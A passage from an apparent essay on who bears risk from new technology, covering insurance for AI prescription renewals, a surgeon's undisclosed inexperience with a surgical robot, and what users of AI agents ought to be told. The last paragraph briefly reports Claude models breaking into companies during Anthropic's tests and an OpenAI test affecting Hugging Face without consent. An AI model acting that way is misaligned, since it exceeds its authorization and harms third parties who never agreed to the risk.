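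An insurer can't wait for that many, so it has to set the first premiums largely by judgment. It could also require full physician review for coverage until the evidence improves. The insurer would lose money if that requirement were too weak. However, an insurer competing for new customers may relax its conditions, and if premiums don't rise with errors, the insured company has less reason to prevent them. Patients would probably pay for the premiums through higher prices.

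Insurance also does nothing about harm that nobody claims for. Utah's medical board worried about patients who stay on an outdated drug for years because no physician reconsiders it. Few of those patients would learn that they could have been better off, so courts and insurers would rarely hear from them.

### Telling the people who bear the risk

Bildsten was honest when he told Taylor he was "just starting" with the robot, but this didn't help Taylor much in judging the danger. Taylor probably didn't know how many operations Intuitive thought a surgeon needed, or that he was a poor choice of patient for a beginner.

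Many patients seem to get less than that. Lack of informed consent was a claim in 31.1% of the lawsuits in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, which links these claims partly to surgeons who hadn't disclosed how far along the learning curve they were. The review gives no details of individual cases, so it is unclear how often the surgeon said nothing and how often the patient misunderstood. Patients who sue also have a reason to say that nobody warned them.

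A surgeon in Bildsten's position could tell the patient that he has done two of these operations with the robot and more than 80 without it, that no proctor will be present, and which colleague has more experience with the robot. The patient could then ask for the colleague, the conventional operation or a proctor. This takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing. The hospital would also have a reason to provide more supervision than its rules require, because some patients would insist on it.

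The number of cases can still mislead, because most patients can't judge how difficult the earlier operations were. A hospital usually can, which is a good reason for manufacturers to warn hospitals as well as surgeons. If every patient who can choose avoids beginners, surgeons will learn on the patients who have no choice, which seems unfair. Offering those patients a proctor would be better than hiding the surgeon's inexperience.

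Users of an AI agent need similar information. Before renewing a prescription through Doctronic, a patient could see whether a physician will check the decision before the pharmacy receives it, and how often physicians have questioned renewals of that drug. These figures might put customers off, so the company may not publish them unless a rule requires it. Many patients wouldn't read them, and some who did would accept the risk because they can't get an appointment.

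The people an agent can harm are often not its users. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the companies that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests had no chance to refuse either.
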